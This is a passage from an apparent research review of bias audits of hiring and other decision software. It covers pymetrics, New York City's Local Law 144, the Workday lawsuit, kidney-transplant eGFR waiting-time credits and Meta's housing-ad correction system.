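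Two of the three authors worked for Parity, an auditing company, so they had a commercial interest in persuading readers that a free toolkit is not enough. But their legal point is sound. It means that the pymetrics audit could not show that the company's models were lawful, and that the later study doesn't show that 82 employers or positions broke the law.

A group ratio also can't identify which individuals lost out. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes changing the details of an application that reveal a protected trait, scoring it again and flagging the decision if it changes. In a test on public data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people the paper defined as harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers relied on group membership. But the paper defined harm as the same change in decision that the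 method looks for, and it did not test a hiring system in use.

### An employment agency with seven steps

Software is often only one part of a longer process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022. An employer sends the agency a vacancy. An analyst turns it into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then does the interviews.

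Overall, the outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. Large differences appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the records further:

- For jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 0.79 times the rate of men.
- Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77.
- Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.30, though this figure comes from only 285 records.
- The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

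An ordinary bias audit would have missed the absence of older people from the agency's records, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the records with official labour statistics. When an age group is completely missing from half a million records, the cause is more likely to be a rule, a registration problem or a gap in the data than a slight preference for younger people, so the next step would be to identify it.

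The gap between men and women in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, so auditors could also have reached opposite conclusions about the same agency depending on which of those years they visited.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of any gap came from the software. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, even to the agency that used it. Analysts kept no record of their keywords or their reasons for leaving people out. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, and about a quarter of the records did not give a gender. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of what a narrow audit would leave unexamined than of discrimination by the agency.

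### DNA software that met the standard

Giving auditors a detailed standard to follow is a common proposal, and a study of forensic software suggests that it helps only if the standard is demanding. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

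Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in casework, and the American standard ASB 018 sets out how. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) read five published reports of these tests. They judged that all five could count as compliant, but found that all five fell short of what the standard was supposed to achieve.

The standard's developers wanted laboratories to find out where the software fails and restrict its use there, but none of the five reports set limits based on failures. Some of the standard's wording makes this omission easy, because a laboratory that must "address" or "consider" a factor can comply with little or no testing of it. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

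In two federal cases, judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, the court treated compliance with the standards as a reason to admit the evidence. If a laboratory can comply without finding the software's limits, a judge may trust the results too much.

Jin and colleagues studied reliability, not differences between groups, and their sample of five reports was small. They also judged the testing from what the laboratories wrote down. But in those reports, as with pymetrics, auditors confirmed that a company had followed a procedure, and buyers could easily take that to mean the product was fair.

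### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Defenders of limited audits can cite Amazon's biased résumé tool, which the public learned about only when a reporter uncovered it years later. Brookings contrasts that case with HireVue's narrow audit, which it considers slightly better than purely private checks. Auditors can also help small vendors that lack their own experts. Even if the audit standard is low, ordinary hiring may not meet it. Frida Polli of pymetrics told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard" and that "most common hiring practices fail" it.

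Polli's claim is plausible, so the later findings don't show that employers would have done better without pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how the same employers chose people before they bought the software. The small disparities for women may even mean that the company's testing reduced disparities between the sexes, though nobody has compared its models with versions built without the tests.

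In the pymetrics audit, Wilson and colleagues recorded exactly what they had not examined, so later readers can see where the audit missed the problem. Brookings considered the audit much more thorough than HireVue's but noted that it gave no bias figures for finished models.

The danger is that buyers read only the audit's verdict. Bana told Smith that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that people tend to take an audit at face value when they buy something. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Bana also warned that the legal risk falls on the employer, not the vendor. An employer that skips its own checks because the vendor passed an audit may be worse off than one that never heard of the audit. Nobody has measured how many employers skip their checks for this reason.

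Voluntary audits probably make the industry look fairer than it is. Auditors told The Markup that companies avoid hiring them because they fear a bad result might bring legal trouble. Companies that do volunteer are likely to be those that expect to pass. The vendor pymetrics opened its code and later its records, and it tried harder than most to remove bias. If its models still showed adverse impact, there is little reason to assume that the models of more secretive companies do not.

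On balance, a narrow audit is worth having when its limits appear alongside its result and someone else checks what it left out. It is much less useful as a certificate. An employer that wants to rely on an audit should at least ask for the impact ratio and the number of applicants for each job it is filling.

### What data would settle the question

To find out how much discrimination audits miss, researchers would need to compare audit results with a fuller analysis of the same systems. That requires several kinds of data that are now hard to get:

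- Every score and recommendation for each position, with the cutoff the employer used.
- Each applicant's race, sex and age, from a source that covers nearly everyone.
- A way to follow the same anonymous person across employers and vendors.
- The employer's final decision, since recruiters may correct a disparity or add to it.
- Later job performance, including that of some people the software would have rejected.

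The last of these needs an experiment. Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the software and see how they do. According to HR Dive, she thinks employers should repeat this regularly because jobs change faster than the algorithms do.

Brookings also proposes giving auditors direct access to data, code or models, and having them choose a random sample from each type of model. In the pymetrics audit, the company itself drew the random sample of client projects.

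Vendors rarely give researchers this kind of access. Bommasani and colleagues got their data from pymetrics, which provided it voluntarily and could remove confidential information but not veto their findings. Their agreement gave them access until the end of 2025 and then required them to delete everything within 24 hours, so other researchers can't check the results by asking them for the records. They fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating.

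They therefore want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, like the one the European Union's Digital Services Act created for very large online platforms. Regulators could also use their existing powers to demand records from vendors, which hold data on the same applicants at many companies. An independent team could then choose audited vendors at random, test every position that had enough applicants, and count how many cases of adverse impact the original auditors had found. So far, researchers have been able to attempt anything like this with only one vendor, because it agreed.

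## Do laws that require audits change what employers and vendors do?

pymetrics invited its auditors in. Employers in New York City have less choice, at least on paper. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids them to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, so most of the evidence on whether such laws work comes from there. Few employers have published an audit, many of the published audits reveal little, and the city has done little to check them. Nobody has shown whether the law has changed who gets hired.

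### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, sort or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the final rule, printed with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one.

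The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains its scope in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to a city office. It doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a bank of résumés or to invite people to apply.

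An employer whose software is covered has four duties:

1. **Obtain an audit every year.** The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the software, and can't have a job with the employer or vendor or a financial stake in either. The city doesn't license auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose and hire one, so these are second-party audits.
2. **Have the auditor calculate impact ratios.** The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.
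3. **Publish a summary.** The employer's website must show the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must also show how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown.
4. **Notify candidates who live in the city.** At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must tell them that it will assess them and what it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough.

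The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Some summaries of the law nonetheless describe this as a right to opt out.

Auditors normally use records of real applicants. They are allowed to combine records from several employers and different kinds of job, even though pooling can hide disparities in particular positions. If there are too few records, they can use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. They are not allowed to estimate anyone's race from a name or address, a method used in research on US tax audits.

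Employers face a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. One of the city's own examples is an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". It includes these results:

| | Applicants | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
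| Black women | 12 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The groups are tiny, so chance could explain much of the difference. But even if the same ratios came from thousands of applicants, the employer could publish the table and keep using the software. The department notes in its guidance that other laws still prohibit discrimination, and it passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

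The law also leaves out age and disability. It takes its race and sex categories from the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has just stopped requiring, so the city may have to write its own definitions.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes.

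| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law. The students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. They also confused the audits with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay reports.

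It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues reject that reading. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use this kind of software.
- It uses the software but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has had an audit done but has decided not to publish it.
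- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and they don't have to announce or defend that decision. When an employer hasn't published an audit, an outsider can't tell whether the law doesn't apply or the employer is illegally hiding its audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

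The 5% figure is also specific to the sample. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops and warehouses. The researchers had also added employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably raised the rate.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish audit results. Wright and colleagues calculate that a continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring such a case. An employer that suspects its software would do badly in an audit may therefore prefer to risk a fine.

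One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. This is the clearest change in behaviour in the study, but whether it helped applicants depends on how the employer's recruiters choose people without the software.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules, but the team published its data and code.

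| Feature | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date given for when the employer began using the software | 86% |
| No job or type of job identified | 62% |

The second row should be zero, because the law compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Many auditors evidently chose a different comparison group. Employers must also publish the date they began using the software, so the fourth row suggests most of these summaries were incomplete. The law doesn't require employers to name the job.

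The first row differs from the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, partly because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, while Wright and colleagues counted ratios. One audit can contain many ratios, and the city's example of a complete audit has 23. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate in the earlier study, about four in ten audits of that size would contain at least one. The rest of the difference may come from the larger and later collection of audits. Some employers did publish results that looked bad, so the law has made some disparities public.

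Missing data makes even the good results uncertain. If x applicants did not state their race, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x).

In one of the city's examples, software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants. Their impact ratio is 0.84, meaning they are selected at 0.84 times the rate of white applicants. The auditor left out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected every one, the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected every one, Black applicants' selection rate would be 1.27 times that of white applicants.

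Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the true impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Using the median can also hide a disparity. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 250 people in each group score above the median. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of scores, because employers choose their own cutoffs.

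About 16% of the reports used test data and so contained no information about real applicants. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, and in another audit the test data gave every group the same selection rate. These audits could not have detected bias in the software, yet an employer could post one on its website. Some vendors and auditors also made broad claims from weak evidence. One auditor said tools had "passed" when race or sex was missing for most applicants.

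### Publicity without comparison

Supporters of outside audits expect publicity to change companies' behaviour, as it did after Gender Shades compared competing products. Under Local Law 144, each employer posts its audit on its own website in its own format, and the city keeps no central collection. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

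This makes it hard for applicants to avoid biased employers and for employers to compare vendors. Even a careful reader may not be able to tell whose results an audit describes. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits of HireVue software posted by different employers, including the airline JetBlue and the drug company Pfizer. The employers may have relied on the same pooled data, which the law allows, but the audits didn't make that clear.

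The audits also give no clear sign that vendors improved their products. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. In the other 12 cases, employers may have stopped using the software or ignored the annual requirement, or the researchers may have missed a later report. Some of the 13 later audits seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Most didn't identify the software version, so a better ratio could have come from a better model, different applicants or a different choice of data.

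The law created work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations and 22 vendors, and some vendors posted audits although the law does not require them to. They may have done so because employers asked for an audit before buying. The law therefore affected vendors' paperwork, but nobody has shown that it changed their models.

Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using the software. The city would publish all the audits in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old ones. This would solve much of the problem of comparing audits, but employers could still decide that the law didn't cover them.

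### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The state's auditors reviewed complaints, made test calls and rechecked some of the city's work.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where the companies had posted the results. The department had a workbook for checking compliance and access to the city's technology office, but used neither when it judged possible violations.

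The count is of potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. The comparison shows that the city missed faults in public documents. Because the 32 companies had all published something, it can't show how many employers that published nothing were breaking the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. A candidate who never sees a notice has little reason to suspect that software made the decision. Complaining was also difficult, because three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

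The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak defence, because a department that rarely looks for violations won't find much evidence of them. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better records and more thorough reviews of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

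In both accounts of the Comptroller's report, firms that sell help with compliance warn employers to expect stricter enforcement. One of these firms, DCI Consulting, employs Timko and Schmidt and carried out the audits for about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

The department has since changed. Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency with more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is developing a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and it is unclear whether the new approach has produced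 a fine. The department's refusal to look for violations predates Levine's main work there, so he could reverse it.

### Duties that go beyond an audit

Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Just publishing a bad result, which is enough for an employer in New York, would not have satisfied that duty. But the legislature postponed the law to the end of June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189. The duty never took effect, so nobody can know whether it would have worked.

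SB 26-189 relies on notice, correction and human review. These rights could help someone whose record contains a mistake, such as a missing qualification or another person's criminal conviction. They are less useful against a disparity between groups. Suppose software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their careers, and women have more gaps than men. A rejected woman may find no mistake in her record to correct, and a human reviewer who looks only at her application won't see that the software rejects women more often. A bias audit could reveal that pattern, but it wouldn't correct mistakes in individual records. A law could require audits and also grant these rights.

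The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and puts most of the burden on the vendor. Before selling the software, the vendor must manage its risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The vendor generally carries out the assessment itself, so this is closer to a first-party audit than New York's system is. Unlike most employers, the vendor can see and change the model, but it is also judging its own work. Regulators can impose large fines if they find the judgement was wrong.

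The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. On either timetable, it is too early for evidence of their effect on applicants.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. But an applicant still has to discover the discrimination and bring a case.

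### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications, is the leading test of whether courts can change what employers and vendors do where audit laws have not. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

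Discrimination claims usually target the employer, but Mobley sued Workday, the vendor used by many of the employers that rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws cover agents as well as employers, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling established only that the claim was legally possible, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

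If the theory succeeds, it will fill a large gap in Local Law 144. A vendor can change a model for all its customers at once, while an employer may not be able to inspect it. The case also covers age and disability, which the city's audits omit. And a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that it would not publish.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action can cover everyone who fits its definition. The decision let the lawyers notify applicants, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday could challenge the group again once both sides had gathered evidence.

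The case against Workday grew during 2026. In June, Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The ruling may matter beyond California if applicants elsewhere can use the state's law against a company based there. It also gives applicants claims that don't depend on the federal disparate impact doctrine, which the US government has retreated from. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent wider groups, including Black applicants, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

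Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings that Workday made in response on 10 November. In one, Workday opposed the proposed classes, which would cover race, sex, age and disability, arguing that they would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the features, which were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

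In the other filing, Workday asked the judge to decertify the age collective. Members must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Mills reports that if the judge agrees, the 15,000 members would have to pursue their claims individually. Few probably would, since one person's claim over a rejected application may be worth less than the cost of expert analysis. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

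Workday's objection has some merit. If every employer configures the software differently, a single impact ratio for all of them could mislead, just as pooled results did at pymetrics. The judge could address this by dividing applicants into narrower groups, such as people assessed by the same feature under similar settings. But the objection also points to a problem that Wright and colleagues found in New York. Applicants often can't tell whether software assessed them, and the companies that know have little reason to tell them. A lawsuit at least lets the plaintiffs demand the records.

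Litigation is slow, however. Mobley's case will be four years old before the judge hears arguments about whether it can proceed on behalf of a large group, and a trial would come later. Litigation also discourages disclosure, because employers fear that a published audit will be used as evidence against them. A legislature could bar the use of honest, published audits as evidence against the employers that publish them, but rejected applicants would then lose some of the best evidence they are likely to get. A narrower protection might work better, such as a lower penalty for an employer that published a disparity and promptly corrected it.

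### How to tell whether an audit law works

The number of published audits can't show whether applicants fare better. To find out, researchers could compare jobs in New York City with similar jobs elsewhere, before and after July 2023:

effect = (change in New York City) − (change elsewhere).

Suppose the average impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.82 to 0.88 in the city, and from 0.82 to 0.86 for the same kinds of job in other cities. The estimated effect of the law would be 0.02, because the ratio rose by 0.04 in the other cities without it. The researchers would need results for each position, and should follow applicants to the final hiring decision.

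Researchers who measure the effect of New York's law by comparing jobs there with jobs in other cities should include every employer, even those that stopped using the software. Otherwise the law might appear to make the software fairer only because the employers with the worst results had stopped using it. Researchers would also need to allow for vendors that changed their models everywhere in response to the law. Those changes would make the software fairer in other cities too, so the comparison would understate the law's effect. They could check for this by comparing vendors that have many customers in New York with vendors that have few.

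Getting the data is the main obstacle. The pymetrics records end in December 2022, six months before enforcement began. Researchers could instead send matched fictitious applications to employers inside and outside the city, but they would have no results from before the law to compare with unless an earlier study covered the same employers and jobs.

Even a good comparison might find no effect because the city hardly enforced the law. The city could learn more by inspecting employers chosen at random. It would ask each one what software it uses, why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply, and how each group of applicants has fared. A year later, it would collect the same hiring figures from those employers and from a random group it had not inspected. This would test the effect of enforcing the law rather than just having it, much as the trial of pollution auditors tested a change in who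 paid them. The department has said it waits for complaints because its resources are limited, but inspecting a random sample of a few hundred employers would require far fewer inspectors than checking the whole city.

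## Do fairness fixes leave affected groups better off?

Better enforcement of audit laws would help people only if the fixes that follow an audit benefit them. There is little evidence on this from hiring; the best comes from health care and advertising.

A fix can improve a fairness score, change a decision or improve someone's life, and people often report one of these as if it were another. Suppose a hospital corrects the software that picks patients for extra care. The new scores may reflect illness equally well in Black and white patients, and the hospital may therefore enrol more Black patients. Neither result shows that those patients became healthier, because that also depends on whether the extra care works. An improved fairness score may also not last once the model is used on real cases, as Amsterdam found when it reweighted a welfare fraud model.

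### Health-risk scores

Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs so they can offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the scores one widely used program gave to about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared how sick Black and white patients with the same score were by counting chronic conditions and looking for signs of poorly controlled illness, such as high blood pressure.

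At the score where the hospital automatically flagged people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software scored patients by predicting their future costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

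The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They separately trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, but raised it much less than the simulated swap did.

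The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new score reduced the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score by 84%.

All of these results are fairness scores or simulated decisions. The study did not follow patients enrolled in the programme because of a corrected score, and it is unclear whether anyone has since measured their health. Sicker patients plausibly have more to gain from extra care, but choosing patients more fairly will do little for their health if the programme itself does little to help them.

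### Kidney transplants

The evidence is much better for kidney transplants, where researchers have measured what patients received. Doctors use a person's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A low estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means poor function. Some studies had found higher creatinine in Black people, so two widely used formulas multiplied a Black patient's estimate by about 1.16 or 1.21, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

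In the United States, a patient who has not started dialysis can begin to collect waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's eGFR is 18 without the multiplier, multiplying by 1.16 raises it to 20.9, so the patient doesn't qualify, although a white patient with the same age, sex and blood test result does. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.

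In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate…* (2021), Zelnick, Leca and colleagues studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Patients reached the threshold for transplant eligibility sooner when the formula used to estimate kidney function left out race. The common formulas also matched direct measurements of kidney function poorly. Removing the race term can therefore end a systematic delay in eligibility without making the estimate accurate for each person.

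The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race from these calculations in July 2022. That helped people who had not yet joined the waiting list, but did not restore the waiting time that others had already lost. So from 5 January 2023 the network also required hospitals to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-free formula, and to backdate their waiting time.

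Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the newest study of this policy in March 2026. It covers 181,314 candidates between January 2022 and June 2025, of whom 56,344 were Black. HCPLive reports these results:

| | |
|---|---|
| Candidates who received credit | 21,119 |
| Median time credited | 1.7 years |
| Total time credited | 51,061 years |
| Change in transplant rate for Black candidates when the policy began | +5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0) |
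| Change for all other candidates | Not significant (95% interval −1.8 to 0.7) |

The average credit was about 2.4 years, higher than the median because a few people had lost far more time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the average wait for a kidney at three to five years, so for many people the credit covered a large part of the wait.

After the initial jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell by about 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for everyone else fell equally fast, so the credit probably did not cause the decline.

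The credit wasn't assigned at random, but the results suggest that it caused the increase. Waiting time helps decide who gets a kidney from a deceased donor and matters much less when a living relative or friend donates one. After the policy began, Black candidates received more kidneys from deceased donors, while the rate of transplants from living donors did not change significantly. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar pattern in the 14 months before and after the change. Its analysis of 166,099 candidates adjusted for age, insurance, time on dialysis and other characteristics.

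Kidneys are scarce, so giving more to Black candidates could leave fewer for others. If every extra kidney for a Black candidate would otherwise have gone to someone else, the transplant rate for other candidates should have fallen by roughly 5.3 × 31/69, or 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The largest fall within the measured interval is 1.8. Other candidates may have lost a little, but probably less than 2.4 per 1,000, perhaps because the total number of transplants was growing.

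Many people who had lost waiting time didn't get it back. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received credit. Another 104 lacked the required laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Those without credit were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken while they were on dialysis. The policy therefore worked better for people who had seen a doctor and had blood tests early in their illness than for those whose care had started late.

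According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, the researcher Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received credit for lost waiting time in the first year or so. Some of the other candidates had lost no time, because their eGFR was never in the range where the multiplier made a difference.

This is the strongest case of a fairness fix changing decisions, and getting a transplant is nearly the same as being better off. But Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in how deaths on the waiting list changed after the policy began, and most of the people who received credit were still waiting. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* says that researchers still need to examine longer-term outcomes.

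The credit is also close to the algorithmic reparation that Davis, Williams and Yang propose, since it gives priority to members of a group because of past harm. It had an unusual advantage because hospitals could calculate from old blood tests how much time each person had lost, whereas nobody could calculate the loss for most families who were refused mortgages.

### Meta's housing advertisements

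In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case in which the US Justice Department alleged discrimination in its housing advertisements. Meta's software decides which users see an advertisement, and it can favour one group even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone in a city. Meta agreed to build a system to correct this, called the Variance Reduction System.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Whenever a user could see an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction in which each advertisement's value is

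bid × estimated chance that the user will respond + quality score.

If the software predicts that women will click on an advertisement more often than men, it will tend to win more auctions to show the advertisement to women. The correction periodically checks who has seen a housing advertisement and raises or lowers the bid to shift the balance of viewers.

For each group, Meta compares two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertising recently shown to people whom the advertiser wanted to reach. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times this particular advertisement appeared. What the settlement calls variance is half the sum of the gaps:

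variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If men and women each make up 50% of an advertisement's eligible audience, but it appears to men 40% of the time and to women 60% of the time, the variance is 10%. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes.

The settlement sets a minimum share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit. For those that appear at least 1,000 times, the targets are:

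| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks whether Meta meets these targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse totals for each advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance. Guidehouse can't inspect the data behind the totals, doesn't run test advertisements and receives no information about costs.

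Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. The formula counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. If the audience is half men and half women, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

The targets also count a small advertisement as much as a large one. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with data on about 33,000 political advertisements. If Meta met the 81% target for race by leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, it would leave out 79% of the times an advertisement was shown. The researchers don't claim that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's review wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

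### What happened to the advertisements' audiences

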